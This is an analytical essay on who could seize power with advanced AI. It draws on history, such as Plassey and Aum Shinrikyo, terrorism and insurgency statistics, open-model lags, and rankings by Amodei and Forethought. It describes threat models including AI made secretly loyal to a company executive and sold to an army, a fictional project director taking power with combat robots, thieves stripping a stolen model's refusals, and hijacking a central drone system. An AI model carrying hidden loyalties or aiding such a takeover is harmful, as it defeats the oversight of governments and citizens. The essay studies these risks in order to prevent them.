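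Rivals are close behind, at least in public models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from the Arena website, where people compare the answers of two models. In March 2026 Anthropic led OpenAI by 22 points, with xAI and Google in between. Under the chess formula behind such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time. But popularity with users is a poor measure of skill at hacking or military planning. Anthropic and OpenAI also reportedly have unreleased models well ahead of their public ones.

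Automated research could also widen a small lead. If a company three months ahead of its rival doubles its research speed while the rival does not, after a year it will be 15 months ahead, measured in progress at the old speed. If the rival reaches 1.8 times the old speed, the lead will be only about five months. Rivals are automating too. By November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday, according to Pistillo and colleagues. So a decisive lead would require one company to automate much better than the others, or to keep a breakthrough to itself.

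A company with such a lead might stop selling its best models. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that this could make commercial sense, because the company could use the models to build products that its customers cannot match. But it would lose the revenue from selling access, which matters to companies that must pay for enormous data centres. Altman has disavowed the idea and said that concentration of power with AI is "a terrifying thing".

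Finally, the state can intervene without passing a law, as the Pentagon did against Anthropic. In spring 2026 the White House reportedly asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Transformer notes that the government had no specific authority to block the model, and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, though this would have worsened relations. But officials can only intervene against something they know about, so a company leader who could keep his best systems hidden would have longer to make up for having no army.

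### The company that took Bengal

The English East India Company, a trading firm with a royal charter and its own soldiers, took over Bengal, a rich and populous state. At Plassey in June 1757, about 3,000 company soldiers under Robert Clive defeated a far larger army led by Bengal's ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah. Clive had made a deal beforehand with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, who kept his troops out of the fighting and then took the throne. Bengal's leading bankers supported the plot.

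The Company deposed Mir Jafar in 1760, when he could not pay what it demanded. His successor fought the Company and lost. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, who still had legal authority over Bengal but little power, granted the Company the right to collect taxes there and in neighbouring provinces. The Company could now pay its army from a state's tax revenue.

An ambitious AI executive could use some of the East India Company's methods. The Company had better-drilled troops than its opponents, but it won at Plassey largely because it had recruited an insider on the other side, and it got the legal title afterwards. In 1766, many of its European officers in Bengal resigned together over a cut in their allowances. Clive broke the protest by bringing in replacements from Madras and relying on his Indian soldiers. OpenAI's directors had no replacements when staff threatened to leave in 2023, but a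 company with automated researchers would.

The comparison with the East India Company fails mainly because the Company already had an army. An AI company would have to acquire one or take control of somebody else's. The Company also faced an insecure young ruler whose own commander and bankers wanted him gone. The American and Chinese governments are far stronger, and they can reach the offices and data centres of the companies they might need to stop. In 1757 the Company's own government was half a year away by sea and did not want to save the ruler of Bengal.

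The Company's directors were just as far away and learned of Clive's decisions months later. He and other employees made fortunes in Bengal while shareholders took the risk. The people who seized the state were therefore staff on the spot. But Clive commanded troops, which no engineer does, so his case is not a strong reason to worry about ordinary engineers.

The Company was much better at conquering than at governing. It kept collecting taxes during the famine of 1769–70, in which millions of people may have died, and by 1772 it needed a government loan to stay in business. Parliament used the opportunity to start regulating it in 1773, and the British Crown took over its territories in 1858, after a large rebellion. A strong home government eventually brought the Company under control, but this took a century, and Bengal did not regain its independence.

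This history gives little reason to expect that an AI company could overthrow the government of the country where it is based. The risk is more worrying for small states that buy their administration from abroad. A company whose AI ran such a country's tax office, police records and border controls would have some of the East India Company's advantages, and its home government might have little reason to intervene. Unless the country had automated its army too, the company would still need a military commander willing to betray the government, as Mir Jafar did.

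## Could armed groups, criminals or hackers capture AI?

An armed group has neither a general's troops nor a company's models, so it would have to take both from somebody else. Whether it could depends partly on what it wants. Some groups want to kill people or wreck things, others want to stop a government's work for a while, and a few want to rule. Only ruling amounts to capture. Warnings about terrorists with AI often merge these aims, although a group can be very good at killing and hopeless at governing. A group that wants to rule needs people to keep obeying it, so it can't hide or die after an attack, as killers can.

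### A cult with ministries and nerve gas

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had about 10,000 followers in Japan by 1995, more in Russia, and assets that may have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. It had recruited scientists and a few members of the armed forces. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, expected an apocalyptic war and meant to rule Japan. He first tried to win power in the 1990 parliamentary election, but all 25 of the sect's candidates lost. In 1994 Aum set up its own ministries, modelled on the Japanese government's.

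On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on underground trains in Tokyo, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The sect's leaders apparently hoped to prevent a police raid they knew was coming. The police raided the sect anyway two days later, and arrested its founder, Shoko Asahara, in May.

Aum had also spent years trying to make biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows it killed nobody with them. Better technical advice might have helped it kill people with them, but it would not have given Japanese officials a reason to obey Asahara, whose ministries governed only his own followers.

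### How often outsiders win

Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, use Aum as their example of a group that police ended. They followed 648 groups that used terrorism between 1968 and 2006. By 2006, 244 were still active, 136 had splintered and 268 had ended. Of the 268, 43% had moved into ordinary politics, and 40% had ended because police or intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members. Military force ended 7%. The other 10%, or about 27 groups, achieved their goals.

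Even 10% overstates how often terrorists come to rule, because Jones and Libicki counted a group as victorious if it got what it wanted, which could be much less than ruling a country. On the other hand, some of the groups still active in 2006 could win later. The study's database also recorded only international attacks until 1998, so it may omit groups that fought only in their own countries, and it is hard to say whether those did better or worse.

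Groups do far better once they can fight a war. An insurgency is an armed campaign to overthrow a government or break away from it, and Jones and Libicki use the word only when more than 1,000 people have died. *How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010) examined 89 insurgencies. Governments won 28, insurgents won 26, 19 had mixed results, and 16 were unfinished when the researchers collected their data in 2006.

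| Which cases | Share that the group won |
|---|---|
| Terrorist groups that ended | 10% |
| Terrorist groups involved in an insurgency | 25% |
| Terrorist groups with more than 10,000 members | over 25% |
| Insurgencies that finished, including mixed results | 36% |
| Insurgencies with a clear winner | 48% |

The rates rise down the table largely because the later rows leave out groups that failed early. For example, a dozen people with a bomb appear in a study of insurgencies only if they survive long enough to recruit an army. Groups with fewer than 1,000 members rarely won, but success can also make a group larger, because people like to join a group that is winning.

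In RAND's summary of the insurgency study, insurgents with a state sponsor won about twice as often as they lost, while those whose sponsor withdrew completely lost four times as often as they won. Sponsors may pick likely winners, so their help may explain less of this difference than it seems to. Insurgents who used indiscriminate terror tended to lose. Insurgents also rarely succeeded in urbanised, middle-income countries, which is reassuring about the United States and China.

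The government's competence mattered too. Weak insurgencies won half of the decided cases, and RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), which announced the study, notes that a government can lose through "sheer ineptitude". Countries that were democracies only in name won one of their seven decided wars. So an incompetent ruler seems to help outsiders, though mainly those who already have an army.

### Kabul and Damascus

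Jones and Libicki found that no religious group had ended in victory, and they put al-Qaeda's chance of overthrowing any government close to zero. Since then, religious groups have taken several capitals, including Kabul in 2021 and Damascus in 2024.

The Taliban captured their first provincial capital of the 2021 campaign on 6 August, as the last American troops were leaving Afghanistan, and entered Kabul nine days later. The government listed about 300,000 soldiers and police, but many did not exist because commanders invented names and kept the pay. Real soldiers went without wages, food and ammunition, and the foreign contractors who repaired their aircraft had left. The Taliban offered safety to commanders who surrendered, and each surrender gave the next garrison a reason to do the same.

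In Syria, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) began as al-Qaeda's local branch and broke with it in 2016. It launched an offensive from the north-west on 27 November 2024, took Aleppo within days and reached Damascus on 8 December, when President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia. Unlike Aum, whose ministries had no population to govern, HTS had already governed millions of people in Idlib for years, with courts, taxes and ministries.

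Outsiders can also improve. Connable and Libicki's team rated the Taliban as marginally competent in 2006, but by 2010 the team thought this was certainly no longer true.

### How much do hollow armies explain?

In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge explains why some armies fight much worse than you would expect from their numbers and weapons. A ruler who fears a coup promotes officers for loyalty, limits their training, makes them wait for orders from the capital and discourages them from talking to one another. These practices make it harder to organise a coup, but also to fight a war. Talmadge's best evidence comes from differences within the same army. Most South Vietnamese divisions fought poorly, but one that escaped many of these practices fought well. Iraq's army improved late in its war with Iran, after Saddam Hussein relaxed his controls.

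Syria fits this account. For decades, the Assad family had organized its army to prevent coups, putting relatives and members of its own Alawite sect in the most sensitive posts. But the same army had survived 13 years of civil war, so its design alone cannot explain why it collapsed in 11 days. By then, its foreign allies were less able to help. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that used to fight for Assad. Conscripts' pay was almost worthless, and Assad announced a 50% raise only four days before he fled. Paine's theory predicts that an army built around the ruler's own sect will fight hard because it fears his successors. Assad's army did fight hard for years, but it stopped when its soldiers no longer expected one another to fight.

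Afghanistan fits this pattern less well. President Ashraf Ghani kept replacing his senior commanders in the last months, but theft and dependence on the Americans damaged the army more than any fear of a coup did. In both countries, a hollow army seems to have made a quick victory possible, and the loss of foreign support seems to have determined when it came.

Machines that reliably followed a ruler's orders would remove much of this weakness, because drones do not sell their ammunition or desert. Connable and Libicki treat desertions and defections as some of the best signs that a war is turning, and an automated army might have neither. A ruler as bad as Assad could then hold his capital against a force like HTS, if he could keep the machines supplied and nobody else could take control of them.

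Victory also did not give either group a leading AI company, because rebels tend to win in countries that have none. Each gained control of a state, which can buy technology. In 2025, when the Taliban were no longer a non-state group, their police showed the BBC a network of 90,000 cameras in Kabul and said that the previous government had only 850.

### Free models, a few months late

Outsiders can get good AI by downloading it. On 29 May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on its index of general ability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by task, and was about seven months on a test in which models looked at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

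In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind the frontier at hacking. The best open model in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network with about 20 computers, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that test as a model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

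An attempt on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so a gang with $1 million could afford more than 20,000 attempts. But nobody was defending that network, and GLM-5.2 usually stalled well before the end. AISI also warned that its results do not show whether open models will soon match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking.

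A lag of a few months matters little to a group that wants to cause damage, because many hospitals and town halls will not have fixed their software by then. An open model is much less useful to a group that wants to rule. Everyone can download it on the same day, including the army, which may already have something better, so it cannot give the group exclusive access. And if automated research ever produced several years of progress in four months, a group four months behind would face opponents with vastly stronger AI.

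### What AI did for beginners in a laboratory

Biological weapons are the usual example of how AI might help a small group kill on a large scale. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* also found that AI gave beginners substantial help, but the tasks were computer-based.

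In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus.

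Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show much about AI's effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

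So the models that outscored virologists on written tests gave beginners modest help in the lab, or possibly none. Aum's scientists had also found that knowing what to do was different from being able to do it. The trial is less informative about a team like theirs, because people who already have the manual skills might benefit more from good advice. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help beginners more.

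A group that did succeed would have a weapon that could also kill its own supporters. It could try to blackmail a government, but it would struggle to run a country this way for even a month, because it would have to stay hidden while giving orders and make a new threat each time officials stopped obeying.

### Stealing a better model

Non-state groups could steal a model instead of waiting for an open one. Two well-known leaks involved people who already had access. In March 2023, somebody put Meta's LLaMA online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of a customer leaked a model made by the French company Mistral. Neither was the best model of its time, and companies have much stronger reasons to guard the best ones.

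Hackers who work for a government are the most dangerous thieves of AI models, because they can work for years and have spies bribe or threaten staff. But their theft makes a non-state group powerful only if they keep a copy of the model or sell one. If they hand it over, the person who gains is their head of state, who already has an army. Some state hackers also steal money, as ordinary criminals do. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Criminals who stole a model for themselves would probably want to sell it or hold it to ransom, and they could do either without governing anyone.

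A group that stole a model would escape the company's monitoring and, with enough skill, could remove the model's refusals. It would not have exclusive access, because the company would still have the original. The company would also have far more computers. Suppose it can run a million copies of the model and the thieves can run a thousand. In any contest that depends on the amount of work done, such as searching for flaws in software, the company could do in a day what would take the thieves almost three years. It could also train a successor, and the stolen copy would soon be out of date.

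Matching any fixed level of AI ability does take less computing power over time. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, took about one eighty-sixth as much computation to train as Grok 4, which scored slightly lower six months earlier (though Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative). A group can therefore expect to get AI as good as last year's best fairly cheaply, but its opponents will have newer and more capable models.

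### Fewer people to disrupt a state

Some writers on AI-enabled coups argued in 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos had reduced the number of people needed to disrupt a state. Mythos can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Past coups succeeded with few troops when other units stayed out of the way, so a well-timed attack on communications or transport might achieve what once required many accomplices. Once open models gained similar abilities, smaller and less skilled groups could carry out such attacks too.

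This argument is convincing about disruption. In April 2022, well before such models existed, the Russian-speaking gang Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and then other public bodies. Tax and customs systems were down for weeks, and the new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency. Conti demanded millions of dollars, threatened to overthrow the government and urged citizens to take to the streets. Chaves refused to pay and stayed in office. Conti probably never meant its threat seriously, and it is hard to see how it could have carried it out, because Costa Rican officials had no reason to think their colleagues would start obeying the gang.

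Singh's theory of coups suggests why better hacking would not solve this problem. If an attack cuts the army's communications, the colonels cannot hear from the president, the attackers or each other, so they cannot learn whether everyone else has changed sides. Such an attack would help a well-known general who was waiting nearby with troops. Hackers are therefore more dangerous as an insider's accomplices than on their own, and an insider with their help would need fewer other accomplices.

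Armed groups, criminals and hackers would be in a much stronger position if the army were automated. If one central system directed all the drones, an intruder who broke into it could control them without having to persuade any commanders. This seems to be outsiders' best chance of capturing a country with AI. They would still have to keep control while engineers cut the power, isolated the network and drove out to the bases with replacement parts. An intruder with no people at those bases might control the army for only a few hours before the drones' batteries ran down.

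### Building an army from scratch

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that a non-state actor could build its own automated army. The paper predicts that AI and robots will build more factories and robots, making industry grow extremely fast. It gives a company at the technological frontier as an example of who might do this quickly. Such a company is a non-state actor in the everyday sense, but it already has the AI, engineers and money. An armed group would start with almost none of these.

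The paper also calculates that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, so somebody might build them in secret. The calculation uses half the volume that its own dimensions imply, so the hangar would be packed to the roof. Making the drones would be harder than storing them. Ukraine, by its own count, made about two million drones in 2024, using workshops across the country and a great deal of foreign money. At that rate, making eight billion would take 4,000 years.

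A group could seize a capital with fewer than eight billion drones, and rapid industrial growth would let it build them sooner, but its enemies' output would grow too. If a group can make 1,000 drones a year, a government can make two million, and both double their output every six months, then after five years the group makes about a million a year. That is a frightening number, but the government makes about two billion, still 2,000 times as many. The group would catch up only if its output grew faster, or if the government failed to use the same technology, as an incompetent one might.

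Factories also need land, electricity and a supply of parts, and other people can see them. Islamic State made mortar shells and rockets in large numbers while it held the Iraqi city of Mosul from 2014 to 2017. It could do this because it controlled territory, but that also meant its enemies knew where to bomb. A group could hide in a friendly country, and in Connable and Libicki's data, insurgents who were voluntarily given sanctuary succeeded more often. But a government that allowed a robot army on its soil would surely want to command it.

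### Frightening people into giving up their checks

Outsiders might contribute more to the capture of AI by giving a leader an excuse to seize it than by seizing it themselves. On 27 February 1933 Marinus van der Lubbe, a young Dutch communist, set fire to the German parliament building. Most historians think he acted alone. The next day Hitler's government obtained a decree suspending civil liberties, and its police soon arrested thousands of communists. A group that used AI to black out a large country for a week could give that country's president an equally good excuse to demand sole control of the best models, even if the police had already caught everyone responsible.

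## How do analysts rank the actors, and does the ranking hold?

Analysts who list the people most likely to seize power with AI mostly leave out armed groups and criminals. They disagree about the order of everyone else, partly because they rank different things.

Forethought names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the biggest risks, but it gives no probabilities. The order depends on the route to power. Company leaders are the best placed to create secret loyalties, but a head of state has a better excuse for openly asking the army's machines to obey him. Senior officers could demand the most capable systems on national security grounds.

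Other lists add foreign governments. *AI Integrity* lists nation-states first among those who might tamper with a model, followed by insiders, AI agents with harmful goals, and terrorists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a country's foreign enemies among those who might take over its automated army. Both lists cover actors who could gain control of AI systems, but a foreign spy agency that did so might want to disable a country more than to rule it.

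The clearest ranking comes from Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He worries about those who have the most access to AI, who start with the most political power, or who have a history of repression. He lists four "in order of severity":

| Rank | Actor | Amodei's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Chinese Communist Party | China is second only to the United States in AI, and its government is autocratic and already uses AI for surveillance |
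| 2 | Democracies competitive in AI | AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards against turning its army and spies on its own people |
| 3 | Other non-democracies with large data centres | They could seize the data centres and run advanced AI, though they could not develop it |
| 4 | AI companies | They have the models, the expertise and millions of users, but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure |

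Amodei leaves out individuals and small organisations because he discusses them separately, as actors who might use AI to kill on a large scale. He thinks larger, established actors are more likely to use AI to seize power.

Amodei and Forethought differ most about AI companies. Amodei ranks them last because much of what a company would have to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or "exceedingly suspicious". Forethought fears that a chief executive could sell the army AI that is secretly loyal to the executive. Such a sale would avoid that suspicion, so the disagreement is largely about whether a company could use the state's force without anyone noticing.

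Amodei also runs one of the companies he ranks last, and admits that the subject is "somewhat awkward" for him. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first and uses this to argue for a ban on selling chips to China, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition. But he ranked democracies second while the American government was an important customer, and a month later he was fighting the Pentagon over two of the uses he had warned about. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was treating companies and governments more evenly. He compared AI companies to the East India Company and worried that neither they nor governments could safely be fully entrusted with AI.

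### Does the Chinese Communist Party belong in first place?

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that autocracy is a country's internal characteristic and does not make that country a threat to others. On this view, Americans should ask whether China is aggressive beyond its borders. Amodei himself says the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from the party's AI.

This is a good objection to treating Chinese autocracy as a military threat to the United States, but a weaker one to the ranking. A government that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove does enormous harm even if it never invades anyone. Amodei also argues separately that AI could enable conquest, because a country with far better AI could outwit any opponent and perhaps even defeat its nuclear deterrent. But that argument applies to any country with a big enough lead, and he says the United States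 is ahead.

By Amodei's criteria, the United States and China both start with great political power, and the United States ranks first for access to AI. China ranks first overall only because of its record of repression. That tie-breaker is reasonable for judging where AI is most likely to serve an autocracy, but less useful for predicting where AI would change the most. China's leaders already face few checks, so AI would mainly make their position more permanent, whereas an American president who captured AI would remove checks that still work.

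Amodei also ranks whole governments and companies, while Forethought ranks the people inside them. The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members, and nearly all of them would lose influence if AI gave Xi Jinping an army and a civil service that answered only to him. Some senior party members have the same reason as American legislators to oppose AI that is loyal to one person, although they have fewer safe ways to say so.

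### Power could concentrate without a plot

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups with two others, thinks a list of plotters leaves out much of the danger. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said she and Davidson disagree about how central power grabs are. She puts more weight than he does on wealth and on people's ability to understand what is happening, though both think all three matter.

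In one of Hadshar's scenarios, the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from big technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, and voters pick whoever offers the best handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe. Nobody has cancelled an election or given an illegal order, so the courts and the army would not know when to intervene.

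Hadshar compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or diamonds need their citizens less and often treat them badly. She estimates that oil provides about 90% of government revenue in Equatorial Guinea, 70% in the Gulf states and 30% in Norway. Norway may have stayed democratic because it had strong institutions before it found oil, or because it depends on oil less. These cases don't show which explanation is right, because the Gulf monarchies and Equatorial Guinea were not democracies before their oil wealth arrived. Rich democracies have some protection if institutions matter more, but they may not if dependence matters more, because Hadshar expects AI eventually to produce almost all revenue.

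Gradual change would favour people who already have wealth or office, so it is no reason to rank outside groups higher. It might be a reason to rank company leaders higher, because they could gain influence over a government without needing an army. But Hadshar also says in *New 80k problem profile* that a single person would find it difficult to end up in charge without seizing power. Gradual change is therefore more likely to produce a ruling group, or to weaken a country's checks until one person can easily seize control.

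Hadshar reports no consensus on any of this. Among people who worry mainly about deliberate seizures, some most fear a company chief executive and others a head of state. She wishes researchers better understood the relative importance of sudden and gradual routes to concentrated power.

### Strengths and weaknesses of each actor

The ratings below are rough judgements from the evidence on each actor, and they assume an army still made up mostly of people.

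| Actor | Access to the best AI | Force | Legal cover | Need for helpers | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Has to buy it or compel a company | Commands the army and police, if they obey | Strong, because many preparations are lawful | High until AI replaces officials and soldiers | High, but each step may look routine |
| Senior officer | Only what the army has bought | Commands some of the troops | Weak, because a coup is illegal from the start | High, because other units must join or stand aside | High, because he has to recruit |
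| Company chief executive | Earliest and best | None | Strong inside the company, weak outside it | Low for altering AI, high for taking a country | Low if AI does the work and he controls the monitoring |
| AI company engineer | Good, but supervised | None | None | High, because colleagues review his changes | Fairly high |
| Outside group | Open or stolen models | Little, unless it is already fighting a war | None | High, often including a traitor inside | Low while it is small, high once it grows |

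No actor ranks first on every measure. An alliance between a head of state and a chief executive would therefore be more dangerous than either alone, though each would have to trust a partner who might no longer need him once they had won.

A government could also give both sets of advantages to one person. Forethought imagines an American "Project Prometheus" in 2030 that puts all advanced AI development under one director, Dr Nathan Reeves. He makes the project's AI secretly loyal to himself, and the army buys it because nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect the hidden loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

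### A rough calculation

The chance that an actor captures AI depends on how many people are in a position to try, how likely each is to try, and how likely an attempt is to succeed. Here is an example for a period of ten years, with invented numbers:

| Actor | Number in position | Chance that each tries | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers | 3 | 5% | 40% | 6% |
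| Company leaders | 5 | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Outside groups | 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Multiplying gives the expected number of successes, which is almost the same as the chance of at least one success when the number is this small. For the rulers, that chance is 5.9% if their attempts are independent. The calculation excludes officers because they would probably have to carry out an ordinary coup first. If 100 senior commanders each had a 0.1% chance of trying and a 10% chance of succeeding, they would add 1%.

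Outside groups make ten attempts on average in this example, compared with 0.15 by rulers and 0.1 by company leaders, but they contribute little to the chance of a successful capture. A police force that counted plots would mistake them for the main danger.

Rulers rank first, but their lead is not secure. Company leaders would draw level if their chance of success were 60% instead of 20%, or if it stayed at 20% but each leader had a 6% chance of trying. With a 70% chance of success, their overall chance would rise to 7% and they would overtake the rulers.

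These inputs also affect one another. If plotters wait for good odds, as Capozza argues, more company leaders should try when their chance of success rises. If their chance of trying also doubled, to 4%, their result would rise to 14%.

If the two percentages for company leaders could each be off by up to a factor of three in either direction, their result could be anywhere from 0.2% to 18%. That range includes the rulers' 6%, so the order of these two groups is close to a guess. The same errors would leave outside groups at 0.9% at most, so their low rank is much more reliable, unless the estimate of their chance of success is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

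Published estimates for company leaders span almost as wide a range. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a scenario in which a power-hungry chief executive seizes power using secretly loyal AI. Members of the project's team put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over. These are guesses, and having thought hard about the scenario may make it seem more likely to the team than it is.

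A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the scenario doubted that subtle manipulation by loyal AI would raise the odds of success by more than a factor of ten. For example, odds of one in 1,000 would rise to about one in 100 at most. The commenter had low confidence in this because it depends on how easily someone could shift a country's politics, for example by changing what social networks show people.

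### How many people are in a position to try?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI, and rising costs could reduce their number. A government could reduce it further by merging them into one project. A very good open model would have the opposite effect.

Experts are split on how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which received 362 responses between April and June 2026. For 2035, 46% expected only a few actors, such as two or three, to have this ability, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other organisations. Only 10% chose a point near the middle of the scale.

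More than 60% of respondents said that nationalising a leading company, or a serious accident, would concentrate the ability to build such AI. More than 65% said that a major open model would spread that ability. Nearly 70% expected AI companies to gain more political leverage from AI than any other non-state actor. This last result supports ranking company leaders above armed groups, but political leverage falls well short of capture, and the survey had no question on whether companies would overtake governments.

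The respondents were mostly members of the Council, and 84% of those who gave a location lived in North America. Only 39% rated themselves as familiar with the technical side of AI. Among people aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over, the largest group. However, giving equal weight to the three main age groups would raise the overall share only to about 49%, so the experts would still be split.

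It is also unclear which outcome would be safer. If the number of company leaders in the example above rises from five to 20, and competition cuts each one's chance of success from 20% to 5%, the result stays at 2%. Spreading the technology helps only if each leader's chance of success falls by a larger factor than the number of leaders rises.

### How likely is each to try?

A person's character may matter more here than their position. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) point out that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. They argue that such people often rise to power and could do lasting harm with advanced technology. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* adds Machiavellianism, and psychologists call the four traits together the "dark tetrad".

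A few such people could account for most attempts. Suppose one ruler in ten has these traits strongly and has a 32% chance of trying to capture AI, while each of the others has a 2% chance. The average is 5%, as in the example, but the malevolent tenth would make 64% of the attempts. The winner would therefore probably be much worse than a typical ruler, even before power affected him. Hadshar also suspects that power grabs select for people who lack empathy.

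A commenter on Hadshar's post expects even careless concentration of power to turn out well, because most people's selfish wants run out long before a galaxy's resources do, leaving plenty for everyone else. That may be true of most people, but whoever seizes power is unlikely to be a random person.

Nobody has shown that heads of state have these traits more often than company leaders do, so character is not a basis for ranking one above the other. Malevolent people are also hard to screen for because, as *What is malevolence* notes, the traits exist on a continuum and are compatible with moral convictions.

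*Reimagining Malevolence* points out that many tests of psychopathy look for impulsiveness, although psychopaths who control their impulses may do more harm in the long run. An impulsive leader is more likely to announce a self-coup before asking for the army's support, as Castillo did. Tests that catch impulsive plotters but miss patient ones would remove those more likely to fail.

Some people might also try to take power without being malevolent. The fictional Reeves acts because he fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, and he promises a "more rational governance structure". A real chief executive who believed that only he could keep AI safe might find it easy to justify taking control.

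### What would make success more likely?

For company leaders, a large technical lead and sales to the army would matter most. If one company used automated research to pull far ahead, and the army then bought most of its AI from that company, the 70% in the example would look less far-fetched. If the army bought from several suppliers with similar abilities, even 20% might be too high.

A ruler's chance of using AI to concentrate power depends most on how quickly AI replaces soldiers and officials, and on whom it obeys. In June, Amodei proposed that autonomous weapons should respond to court orders and legislation, and that governments should ban their domestic use. Either rule would reduce that chance if it actually controlled what the weapons did, but would reduce it much less if the president could suspend the rule in an emergency.

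For outside groups, the developments to watch are the theft of a company's best model and an army making all its machines depend on one central system. But their chance of success would have to rise sixtyfold, to 0.6%, for them to match the rulers in the example.

Hadshar doubts that slow military purchasing will give everyone time to notice these changes, because an army with little experience of checking AI could wait for years and then buy a lot at once, in a crisis or because a rival had done so. She points out that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years. A ranking based on how few robots an army has today could therefore become obsolete within one president's term.

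## Do safeguards against one actor strengthen another?

Keeping a powerful model secret protects it from hackers and armed groups, but leaves it with the few people who already control it. Publishing the model ends their exclusive access, but terrorists can then download it too, and nobody can take it back from them.

If capture were the only danger, sharing would be better than secrecy under the invented figures in the rough calculation. Shutting out every outside group would lower the total chance of capture by 0.1 percentage points. Secrecy would cancel that gain if it raised each company leader's chance of success from 20% to just 21%. But outside groups can shut down hospitals or kill many people without capturing anything, which is a strong reason to restrict some models.

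A company can also give a model to selected organisations only. Much then depends on who draws up the list, and for what purpose.

### Who got Mythos

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of its Mythos model, but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their own software first. Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Government agencies such as the National Security Agency also had access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*.

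Anthropic chose the partners for Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people affected is sensible for protecting software, but it would rarely select a newspaper, a court or a local election office, which might need protection most during a self-coup.

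The project can also make insiders less dangerous, because nobody, including Anthropic's staff, can exploit a repaired flaw. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. But they were finding flaws faster than they could check and repair them, and in the meantime a few people knew about flaws that could affect everybody else.

The restrictions did not keep everyone out. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) describes how a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, so its exclusive access would be temporary unless it kept producing better ones.

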